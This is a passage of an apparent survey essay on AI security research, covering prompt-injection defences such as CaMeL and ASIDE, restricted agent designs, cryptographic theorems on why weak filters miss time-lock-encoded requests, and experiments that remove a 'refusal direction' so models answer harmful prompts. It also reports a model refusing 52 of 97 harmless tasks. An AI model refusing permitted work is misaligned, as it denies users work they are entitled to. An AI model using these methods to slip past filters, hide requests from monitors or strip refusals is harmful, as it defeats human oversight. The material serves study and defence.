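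Tag tracking also has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that information can leak through steps that a program skips. For example, a program might set a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an e-mail mentions a merger. If the e-mail doesn't mention one, the program never changes the variable, so the variable keeps its trusted tag even though its value now reveals something about the e-mail. Each such leak reveals one yes-or-no answer, which most systems of this kind tolerate. CaMeL can leak more because it retries failed programs, and each failure may depend on protected information. Better engineering could close these leaks, since they come from the interpreter and not from the language models.

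Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more basic problem when several protected agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. It directed two other agents, one that could search the applicant database and one that could send Slack messages and e-mails. Each of the three agents ran CaMeL separately, without additional security rules. Someone had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

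The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated everything in that request as trusted and so added an e-mail to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this gap if even one tool returns untrusted data.

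Their repair again uses separate channels. One agent passes instructions to another as a message and data as sealed variables, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. They tested this on five models, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and none succeeded against the repaired version. All the attacks that got through individual CaMeL exploited a handover between agents. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without protection, but the attacks came from a fixed benchmark and didn't adapt to the defence.

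### Separation inside the model

CaMeL leaves the language models unchanged. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, instead build the distinction into the network. When a token enters a language model, the model looks up its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's command as in a stranger's e-mail. ASIDE divides the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

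(a, b) → (−b, a)

The dot product of the two versions is a·(−b) + b·a = 0, so the data version of every word is perpendicular to its instruction version. Both versions have the same length, and the change adds no parameters. The surrounding software marks which tokens are data, so an attacker can't change a token's status with persuasive text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples so it learns to use the two versions.

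Zverev and colleagues did this with six open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using about 52,000 examples and no attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or among the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is among the data. ASIDE raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models fine-tuned without the rotation, which had only special markers and an explanatory prompt to distinguish instructions from data. The models remained about as useful, except that one scored lower on one of two measures.

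The average attack success rate also fell, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of instructions hidden in text and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The rotation itself seems to be responsible. When Zverev and colleagues gave the planted text the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, the model followed that text almost twice as often.

These results show that the weakness depends partly on design, because a small change to the architecture reduced it with little loss of usefulness. But the protection is far from complete. More than a quarter of the attacks on one benchmark still worked, and on a harder version of it the smallest Llama 2 model did slightly worse with ASIDE than without. The tests also covered only single exchanges, in which the roles of instruction and data are clear. ASIDE gives the network better information about where text came from but doesn't prevent it from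 acting on that text. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with systems like CaMeL, which could make the reader harder to fool.

### Restricting what the agent can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent with broad powers can offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current language models. They ask which kinds of agents can be made safe today, and propose six designs based on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

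| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which approved action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and answers in a narrow format, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
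| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | What the reader returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program before reading outside data, as in CaMeL | The values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes the reply | The action chosen before the deletion |

A restriction on tools can be weaker than it looks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files. A planted instruction could still make it use those two commands to put private documents on a public drive. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only with a category, a malicious file can affect only how that file is handled. The assistant can still sort a folder, but it may struggle with requests that can't be split into one question per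 file.

Proponents of this view expect an assistant that handles e-mail and a calendar to lose little capability by following a fixed plan. When asked to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant doesn't know in advance how many messages it will send or to whom, but its plan can include a loop over a list that the program fills in later. The content of untrusted e-mails should hardly ever determine which kinds of action the assistant takes. Replies are riskier, because an attacker's e-mail could lead the assistant to gather private information and hide it in the answer. A fixed plan won't prevent this, so the assistant also needs rules about where information may go.

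### The cost in completed tasks

The usual objection is that such designs give up flexibility for safety. A general agent looks at the result of each step before choosing the next, which a fixed plan rules out. Debenedetti and colleagues reported a moderate drop in performance, with CaMeL completing 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, chat and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

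Newer measurements show a larger drop in completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They used 112 tasks, after removing 29 that nobody could complete. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The repaired version of CaMeL for several agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The tests used no security rules or requests for approval, so these figures don't include their effect.

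Most of the failures happened because the agents planned before they had the information they needed. Sometimes a tool's output showed that another step was needed, but the agent's program had no branch for it. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution. A better planner can anticipate more of these situations, which may explain why the stronger models lost less performance. But the pattern had exceptions, and five models are too few to show that the loss will disappear.

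The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a version of CaMeL whose planner never sees the screen. The planner has to prepare for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice, so it writes programs that average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than 4 branches for AgentDojo plans.

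With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, this system completed 62 of 109 tasks in at least one of five attempts. The claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on this result and depends on someone being able to tell which attempt worked. On the first attempt, the system completed 31 tasks (28%). It used about 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

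Security is also weaker when an agent operates a computer through its screen. A rule can restrict who receives an e-mail, but it can't reliably check "click at this position", because the effect of the click depends on what is displayed there. Foerster and colleagues found that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could send the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan already included dealing with cookie notices. They tried two defences, one that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one that used a different model as a second check. Neither stopped all the attacks, and the stricter settings blocked many harmless actions.

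The objection is right that separation reduces performance, and for computer use the loss is currently large. It is less convincing as an argument that capability and vulnerability are inherently linked, because much of the loss comes from poor planning, which is unrelated to whether a model follows instructions from untrusted sources. Foerster and colleagues raised the number of tasks completed within three attempts from 11 to 35 out of 60 without letting the planner see the screen, mainly by giving it better instructions and a way to check its assumptions.

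Some flexibility can't be recovered this way. If a user says "do whatever this e-mail asks", the user wants the assistant to follow the e-mail's instructions, and a design that prevents this removes the capability along with the vulnerability. The user could declare that e-mail trusted, but then the assistant would also trust any instructions hidden in it. Capability and vulnerability are coupled for tasks of this kind, but in most of the tasks in these benchmarks, the user decides what to do and the outside text only supplies details.

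The comparison with an unprotected agent also assumes that the owner would give both agents the same permissions. A company that won't let an unprotected agent handle its customers' mail benefits from a protected agent that it can connect, even if that agent is less flexible. Caution inside the model can also make an agent less useful. In a version of AgentDojo that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for several agents, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no attack. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case it might refuse less in ordinary use.

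### Capability control as a separate goal

CaMeL can work without understanding the text it guards against, because ordinary software can record where the text came from. That doesn't help when the dangerous request comes from the user. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) make a broader proposal in *Position* that covers this case. They argue that developers should treat capability control and alignment as separate goals, and define capability control as setting hard limits on what a system can do, even when someone tries to get around them.

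On this view, alignment depends on context. A request may be acceptable in a classroom and illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit would apply whatever the context or stated reason, for example by prohibiting detailed help with making a human pathogen more lethal. Proponents argue that developers who think of such limits as a by-product of alignment tend to rely on training and neglect other places to impose them.

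Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish three places where developers can intervene: the data a model learns from, its weights or activations, and the controls around the finished system. Filtering data works only if it catches nearly all the relevant material. Further training can undo changes to the weights. Controls around the system can be exact. For example, software can deny an agent access to a bank account after the agent has read untrusted text. But anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without them. Because each approach has a different weakness, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend using all three.

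This partly answers the alignment paradox, because an attacker who reverses a model's distinction between good and bad behaviour still has to get past a permission check, which contains no such distinction to reverse. The benefit of several layers depends on how independent their failures are. If three layers each missed one attack in ten and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get through, but if all three missed the same attacks, one in ten still would.

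The paper is an argument and reports no experiments. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the performance models lose in alignment training comes from imposing limits, not from teaching them to follow human intent. They point to models that refuse harmless requests, but developers usually do both kinds of training together, which makes the conjecture hard to check. A "hard" limit may also be soft in practice. Software can determine exactly whether an agent has permission to use a bank account, but enforcing a ban on pathogen advice requires classifiers to recognise such advice, and they make mistakes.

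Siddiqui and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits. They reply that the limits are for cases in which alignment fails. The second is that dangerous knowledge is too entangled with useful knowledge to remove. They concede much of this, since vaccine research and the creation of pathogens draw on the same virology, and a model might use the harmless facts that remain to reconstruct what developers removed. They still defend the attempt because most attackers have limited resources, so making an ability harder to reach protects against many of them.

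## The view that safety has to be part of the model's own capability

People who hold this view think it is a mistake to build a capable model and leave a weaker component to decide what is safe. For example, a small classifier that has to enforce a ban on pathogen advice may not understand everything that a powerful model does. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that "an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". They support this with theorems about safety filters, which they prove using cryptography.

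### Puzzles that take time to open

The theorems rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known kind in 1996. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The setter has a shortcut because they chose n as the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who knows the primes can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

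Suppose r is 2, n is 77 and t is 10. The solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, and ends at 16. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 gives the same answer, 16. 77 is easy to factor, but nobody knows how to factor a well-chosen n of many hundreds of digits in a reasonable time. With such an n, the setter still needs only a few thousand multiplications, even if the solver needs a trillion.

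Extra processors don't help the solver, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that solvers have no other shortcut, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades. A large quantum computer could break puzzles of this kind, though newer ones rest on problems that may resist it.

Suppose a model can spend 100 seconds on a prompt and its filter can spend 1. An attacker encodes a forbidden request in a puzzle that takes 50 seconds to solve, and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it has to either let the prompt through or block ordinary prompts too. If the model is built to look for such puzzles, it solves this one and answers the request.

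The strongest argument for this view is that only the component that uncovers a hidden request is certain to see it, so that component has to decide whether to answer. Making the model more capable without improving the filter gives attackers more ways to hide a request, which is one way capability and vulnerability are coupled.

### What the prompt filter theorem says

The theorem concerns a filter outside the model. The filter's developer can try prompts on the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it runs. Ball and colleagues assume that harmless prompts are varied, that harmful requests are rare among possible messages, and that time-lock puzzles of the kind described above are secure.

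Let M be any language model that takes time proportional to t for each token, and let G be a source of harmless prompts. According to the theorem, there is a constant ε between 0 and 1 such that someone can always construct another model, M′, and a source of attack prompts, G′, with these properties:

- When G′ hides a harmful request in a prompt, M′ answers almost exactly as M would answer the request itself.
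- On prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves the same as M.
- No filter whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε can tell prompts from G′ and G apart much better than by guessing.

The theorem requires harmless prompts to be varied enough to conceal the puzzle. A choice among 1,000 equally likely prompts carries about 10 bits of information, far too little for a puzzle built on numbers of many hundreds of digits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an airline's assistant that accepts only questions from a fixed menu.

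Harmful requests have to be rare so that M′ doesn't misbehave by accident. Even a harmless prompt decodes to some message, and M′ may have to try several candidate solutions. If one message in a million were harmful and M′ tried 100 candidates, a harmless prompt would set off the hidden behaviour at most one time in 10,000.

The example of 100 seconds against 1 simplifies the theorem, which compares t with t^ε and gives no value for ε. Suppose t is a trillion steps and ε is one half, so that t^ε is a million steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's time could take ten billion steps, so the theorem would not cover it. Such a filter might still fail to open the puzzle, but the proof also requires that the filter learn almost nothing about the hidden request, and shows this only for much weaker filters.

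The size of a model is also an imperfect guide to this gap. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their paper, notes that Meta's Llama Guard 4 filter has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than models like GPT-5. But opening a time-lock puzzle depends on how many steps a system can take one after another. A small filter might open the puzzle if it reasons for as long as the model does, whereas even a large filter would fail if it reads the prompt once and returns a score.

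Two variants of the theorem cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, cryptographers' usual standard for a feasible computation, even if the filter is stronger than the model. In these variants, the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it. Both variants describe a model with a backdoor, so they matter most to someone who installs a model from an untrusted supplier.

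A filter could also rewrite every prompt to try to scramble anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues connect this idea to watermarks, hidden statistical marks that let a developer recognise text from its own model. An attacker can use a watermark that survives a certain kind of editing to get a secret signal through a filter limited to the same kind of editing. This result also requires the attacker and the model to share a key, and no known watermark survives every possible edit.

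### Answers whose harm appears later

Output filters have an advantage over prompt filters because they can read the answer as well as the prompt. In the prompt filter theorem, M′ answers the hidden request openly, so an output filter could still catch the answer. To get past both filters, an attacker also needs the harm in the answer to be hard to detect.

The output filter theorem shows that for every model M, there is another model M′, about as fast, whose answers are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from M's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This is possible because setting a puzzle can take so much less work than solving it that a model can set one it couldn't solve itself. For example, a model could spend 100 seconds writing an answer that contains a puzzle that takes a year to solve. A filter that examined the answer for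 an hour would find nothing wrong with it.

The proof's weak point is its measure of harm, which it constructs together with the model. By definition, an answer counts as harmful if opening its puzzle reveals something harmful. The proof therefore doesn't rule out filters that recognise the harms developers worry about most. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to see, as it often is in plain instructions for making a weapon.

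The short statement of the theorem leaves out a trade-off. The formal proof uses a puzzle so slow that, at realistic key sizes, no human recipient could open it either. Ball and colleagues note that a shorter puzzle would work, but the guarantee would then cover only filters with correspondingly less time. In the conference version, they conclude that output filters fail when they have less computing power than the "downstream environment", meaning whoever or whatever uses the answer.

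Harmful outputs can be hard to filter even when no cryptography is involved. Ball and colleagues imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. A filter would have to predict what happens when hundreds of employees follow the plan, which may take more work than writing it. The example makes the problem the theorem describes more plausible, but the proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

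### From a constructed model to a real one

The theorems show that for any model, someone can build a related model that no external filter using little compute can guard. They don't show that any model in use is like this. Gluch made this point in an April 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the notes, *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the related model is a "freshly-constructed wrapper" around the original, and the theorem doesn't show that an honestly trained model is already open to jailbreaks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) claimed more than the proof shows when it said the results should hold for any filter-based system.

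The notes describe the attacker and M′ as collaborating, while the conference version says that the attack needs no collusion. Both descriptions can be true because someone has to build M′ to look for puzzles and obey what it finds, but any user can then trigger that behavior without a secret key.

Ball and colleagues have a good reason to care about a specially built model. A regulator may want to require a filter for models whose weights it can't inspect. It can promise that the filter works for all of them only if the filter works for the worst one, so a single counterexample would break the promise. A developer that trained its own model and knows it contains no such wrapper is in a better position.

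They also warn against dismissing a weakness because it looks contrived. In 2016, an attacker took over $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed contrived. The attack shows that such flaws can matter, but it gives no way to estimate how many do.

Their experiments are more direct evidence. Ball and colleagues disguised known jailbreaks so that reading them took extra work, and in nearly every comparison, more of the disguised versions than the originals got past two small filters. They also cite later work in which other researchers used the same idea successfully against several commercial chatbots. Nobody had built these chatbots to open time-lock puzzles, but their ability to follow instructions and decode text was enough for weaker ones.

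But the commercial chatbots are also a problem for the third view. According to Ball and colleagues, these models had safety training, decoded the disguised requests and answered them anyway. Their judgment failed even though it was in the same network as their intelligence. The theorems show that a much weaker safety check outside the model can fail, but not that one inside the model will succeed.

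These results also don't rule out every outside protection. CaMeL's checks would still work if a planted instruction were locked in a puzzle, because they depend on where text came from, not what it means. The prompt filter theorem concerns dangerous requests from the user, which CaMeL doesn't cover.

### Who aligns the filter

The theorem based on time-lock puzzles doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but Gluch and colleagues describe two difficulties with using one. First, a filter that can do everything the model can do needs aligning just as much as the model does, and a developer who knew how to make such a filter trustworthy could use it in place of the model. Second, an equally powerful filter might still fail on inputs designed to fool it.

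Even a filter that understands as much as the model has fewer ways to cause harm, because it can only approve or block, while the model can write software and send e-mails. This is a reason to keep the filter separate rather than use it in place of the model. Companies likewise employ auditors who know as much about accounting as the people they check. But a filter that repeated all the model's work would roughly double the computation, whereas Anthropic's improved filters added less than a quarter.

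An older defence lets a classifier abstain. In the version described in the lecture notes, the classifier abstains on a new item if it finds two rules that agree on all its training examples but disagree about that item. This works well on strange inputs. In the filter theorems, though, a weak filter can't distinguish the harmful prompt from a harmless one, so a filter that declined to approve the harmful prompt would also decline to approve the harmless one.

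The conference version ends with the stronger claim that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorems don't establish this. They rule out filters much weaker than the model, but they don't cover a wide range of stronger filters or prove that a filter with equal resources would be enough.

They also apply only to filters that can't see inside the model, and looking inside may take much less computation than matching the model's resources. A probe like the one in Anthropic's newer system could wait until the model had solved the 50-second puzzle, then check whether the activations indicated a harmful request. This could fail if the model was built to deceive its overseers, because it might not represent the request in a form the probe can read.

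### The dispute over Scientist AI

A rival proposal would leave the judging to a very intelligent system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain what the system observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system would help researchers and could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. For instance, before an agent ran a laboratory experiment, the guardrail might estimate the probability of serious harm, and ordinary software would block the experiment if the estimate was too high.

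Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the design in *The Scientist AI*. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two, and claim that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". They work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to pursue this research.

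Ball and colleagues object to using Scientist AI as a guardrail. In one suggested setup, one Scientist AI proposes experiments and a more powerful one assesses their safety. They argue that, under the output filter theorem, even the more powerful system may miss some dangerous proposals. They add that if Scientist AI is trustworthy by design, it is unclear why its proposals need a second system to check them. They also argue that a Scientist AI that screens prompts for a more powerful agent can't reliably block every harmful prompt.

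According to Ball and colleagues, the 2025 proposal accepts that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees. They ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system, since Scientist AI would have similar abilities and probably cost about as much to run.

The two sides are partly discussing different separations. Ball and colleagues object to a judge that understands less than the system it judges. Bengio and colleagues want to separate understanding from goals, and their guardrail would have both intelligence and judgment. If the guardrail really were as capable as the agent, the main form of the prompt filter theorem would no longer apply. The question about cost would remain, and the output filter theorem would still apply, at least to harms that take more time to work out than the guardrail has.

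Ball and colleagues also conclude that a safe system needs agency, because the only way to judge some actions is to carry them out. Their proof doesn't support this conclusion, and carrying out a dangerous experiment to learn whether it is dangerous doesn't protect anyone. A system that can't assess an action in time could refuse it or ask for more time, although it would then also refuse some harmless actions.

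LawZero has since developed a formal argument relevant to the question of who aligns the filter. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) argues that the same constraints that make the predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. In an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. That conclusion depends on how training searches among predictors, because those with goals could be rare overall but common among the ones training favours.

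An honest guardrail could still be wrong. If it had one second to examine a prompt containing a puzzle that takes 50 seconds to solve, it could truthfully report that it found nothing harmful. According to LawZero's summary, the argument addresses only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. The argument therefore helps address whether a powerful filter would be trustworthy, but it doesn't answer the objection that a weaker filter would be unable to detect the danger.

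Bengio's recent work has moved somewhat closer to the third view. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that safety follows "if we can bake honesty into AI", which he hopes to do by changing the training objective and how the system processes data. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reports that Bengio now believes developers can turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If so, there would be less need for the untrusted agent that the guardrail was meant to watch. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late because matching the most capable models costs so much. Falling behind would also bring back the gap in computing power that the prompt filter theorem depends on.

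### What the view asks of designers

Ball and colleagues argue that a government body that audits AI models should be able to examine their internals, including the weights, because testing a model from outside can't rule out a hidden mode like the one in M′. Access makes better checks possible but doesn't guarantee that auditors will understand what they find. If auditors receive their own copies of the weights, thieves also have more places to steal them from. Letting auditors work on the developer's servers would reduce that risk.

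A more ambitious goal is safety that nobody can remove without making the model less capable. The filter theorems give no method for achieving this, but a developer could test for it by trying to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests and measuring its other abilities before and after. Suppose the share of harmful requests it refuses fell from 95% to 5% while its score on a chemistry exam fell from 80 to 79. Its safety would then be almost entirely separable from its knowledge of chemistry. If the exam score instead fell to 30, removing the refusals would also have removed most of the chemistry knowledge that someone could misuse.

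"Judgment" here covers two things. One is the ability to recognise harm, which may well be inseparable from intelligence, since a system that understands chemistry can often tell that a substance is poisonous. The other is the tendency to refuse after recognising harm. The drug-discovery software that proposed toxic molecules was excellent at recognising harm, but its owners could still reverse its aim. Designers would have to tie refusal to the ability itself, for example by training a model so that its refusals depend on the same internal recognition of harm that it uses for other work.

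Making a model's safety impossible to remove would sometimes hurt honest users. A toxicology laboratory might have a good reason to want a model that answers questions other models refuse. With today's designs, a developer can relax the refusals for that customer and leave the rest of the model much as it was. If that were impossible, the laboratory would have to accept the refusals or use a model that knows less about poisons.

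## Whether better-aligned models are easier to turn

If West and Aydin are right, safety training should make a model easier to push into the opposite behaviour, at least for someone who can access its activations. This would require a simple internal change that reverses the model's behaviour on many different requests and works better in models that developers have aligned more thoroughly. Researchers have good evidence that such a change exists for refusals. Whether it works better in better-aligned models is much less clear, because most of the relevant experiments vary something other than alignment.

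### Removing and adding a direction

The first evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which estimated the refusal direction in open-weight chat models by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, a method called difference of means. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) used the same method with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, taking the activations at one layer and one token position and scaling the resulting vector v to a length of 1. The subtraction mostly cancels anything both sets of prompts share, such as the chat format, but it keeps accidental differences between them. If the harmful prompts were all shorter, for example, v would partly reflect length.

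To remove the direction, a researcher subtracts from the activations h the part that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and v were (1, 0), removing the component along v would leave (0, 4). This erases whatever the model had represented along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. To add the direction, the researcher uses ordinary steering.

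According to Chua and colleagues' summary of the 2024 results, removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful prompts, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both tests are necessary because removing the direction shows that the model depends on it to refuse, while adding it shows that it is enough to produce refusals.

Later tests mostly gave similar results. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) automated the choice of direction and tested the method on eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction removed, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to about 90% of the test prompts and Llama-3.1-8B to about 63%. With the direction added, Llama refused almost every harmless prompt. But Gemma-2-27B gave no harmful answers with the direction removed, so a single direction doesn't control refusal in every model.

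### How many directions refusal needs

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions are needed to control refusal. It compares two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request because of its training. In what the paper calls a general refusal, the model declines a harmless question, such as one about nuclear fission, because its instructions tell it to refuse everything.

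For each kind, Wang and colleagues built 200 contrasting pairs of texts and used three statistical methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions. They then added or removed all the directions in a set at once. They counted a change as a success only if the answer was also coherent, because a model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing but is not useful to an attacker. A single direction was enough if larger sets worked no better.

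Adding a single direction was enough to produce nearly the maximum effect on safety refusals in both models. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the prompt contained explicit instructions to decline them. Different statistical methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well, so it is a simplification to speak of "the" refusal direction.

Removing even five directions had little effect on general refusals in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also garbled the text. Removing the directions for safety refusals did little to stop general refusals either.

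This contrast supports West and Aydin. Refusals that came from safety training were easier to switch off than those that came from a plain instruction, as one would expect if safety training concentrates refusal in one place. But Wang and colleagues measured safety refusals by comparing activations at the end of harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had answered, and general refusals by comparing activations at the end of finished answers. That difference in timing could explain part of the result, and two small models are a narrow basis for a general claim.

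Models also differ in how easily steering overcomes their refusals. *The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar and Vats, 2026) tested a related form of steering on seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. At the strongest setting, attacks on Llama models succeeded for more than 96% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 68.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering in the opposite direction cut attack success on Llama-3.3-70B from 68.8% to 9.4%, so whoever runs the model can also use the method as a defence.

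Ratnakar and Vats suggest that Llama-3.1 and Qwen differ in robustness because Llama processes harmful and harmless requests alike until its last few layers, while Qwen separates them about 40% of the way through. This can't be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues removed a direction from the middle third of the same Llama model's layers, it largely stopped refusing, so those layers must already distinguish the two kinds of request. The difference in robustness also nearly disappeared on another set of requests, where attacks succeeded 95% of the time on Llama and 90% on Qwen. Ratnakar and Vats attribute the differences to architecture in their abstract, but later acknowledge that training may have contributed and leave the cause open.

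### Steering for something else

A developer can weaken a model's refusals by steering it towards a trait that seems unrelated to safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open-weight models towards or away from traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They sent the steered models 100 harmful requests, either plainly or with one of two simple jailbreaks.

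Without steering, Qwen2.5-14B gave unsafe answers to 4% of the plain requests. Steering it towards "self-awareness" raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Across all the tests, steering increased attack success by up to 57 percentage points and reduced it by up to 50. Attackers in this case don't need access to the activations, because the developer has already steered the model.

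A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of what steering towards it would do. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems, which sounds risky, made models refuse more harmful requests. The cosine between the trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect better. In five of the six models, this cosine had a correlation of between −0.92 and −0.95 with the change in attack success for one of the jailbreaks. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made that attack easier, and vectors that pointed towards it made the attack harder. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no clear relation.

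Capability and vulnerability look coupled here, because a developer who gains control over a model's personality also weakens its refusals. Li and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing the part of each trait vector that lay along the refusal direction. Although this overlap predicts the change in attack success, removing it reduced the average change by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may involve more directions than the one they removed, or that later layers may recreate the part they took out.

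Among the Qwen models, the relation between overlap and attack success became steeper with size. The larger models were harder to jailbreak before steering, so this could be a sign of the paradox. But they also differ from the smaller models in many ways besides alignment, and a model that starts with few unsafe answers has more room for an increase.

### Whether a wider gap makes steering easier

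West and Aydin expect steering to work more reliably when the activations for good and bad behaviour are further apart. Bas and Novak (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, using 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including typing in capitals, talking like a pirate and deceiving people. For each behaviour, they collected 100 examples meant to show it and 100 meant to show its opposite or something neutral. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a steering vector, and another model scored how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour.

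The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.756). With 50 behaviours, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong positive relation is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Bas and Novak also don't make clear exactly what they correlated, because they describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the example texts expressed the trait.

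This counts against the assumption that a wide gap is enough to make a behaviour easy to steer. It doesn't refute the paradox, which is about the same behaviour in better- and worse-aligned models, whereas Bas and Novak compared different behaviours in one model. Behaviours can be hard to steer for reasons unrelated to the gap. For example, steering was bad at making the model imitate Marie Curie, probably because a good imitation requires facts about her life that a fixed vector doesn't supply.

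Some of their other findings are more favourable to West and Aydin. Steering produced misaligned behaviour about as well as prompting did, with an average score of 71.3 out of 100 compared with 69.4 for prompting. More example texts made stronger steering possible, even though the measured gap shrank. The stronger steering fits the toy model, in which an attacker with more data can find the direction more accurately.

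However, steering also made the answers much worse. Across all the tests, their coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and their relevance to the question fell to 44. Those averages include settings far too strong to be useful. At moderate strengths, the trait was clearest and the answers degraded less. An attacker who wants accurate technical help would have to stay within that range.

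### Models with weak alignment

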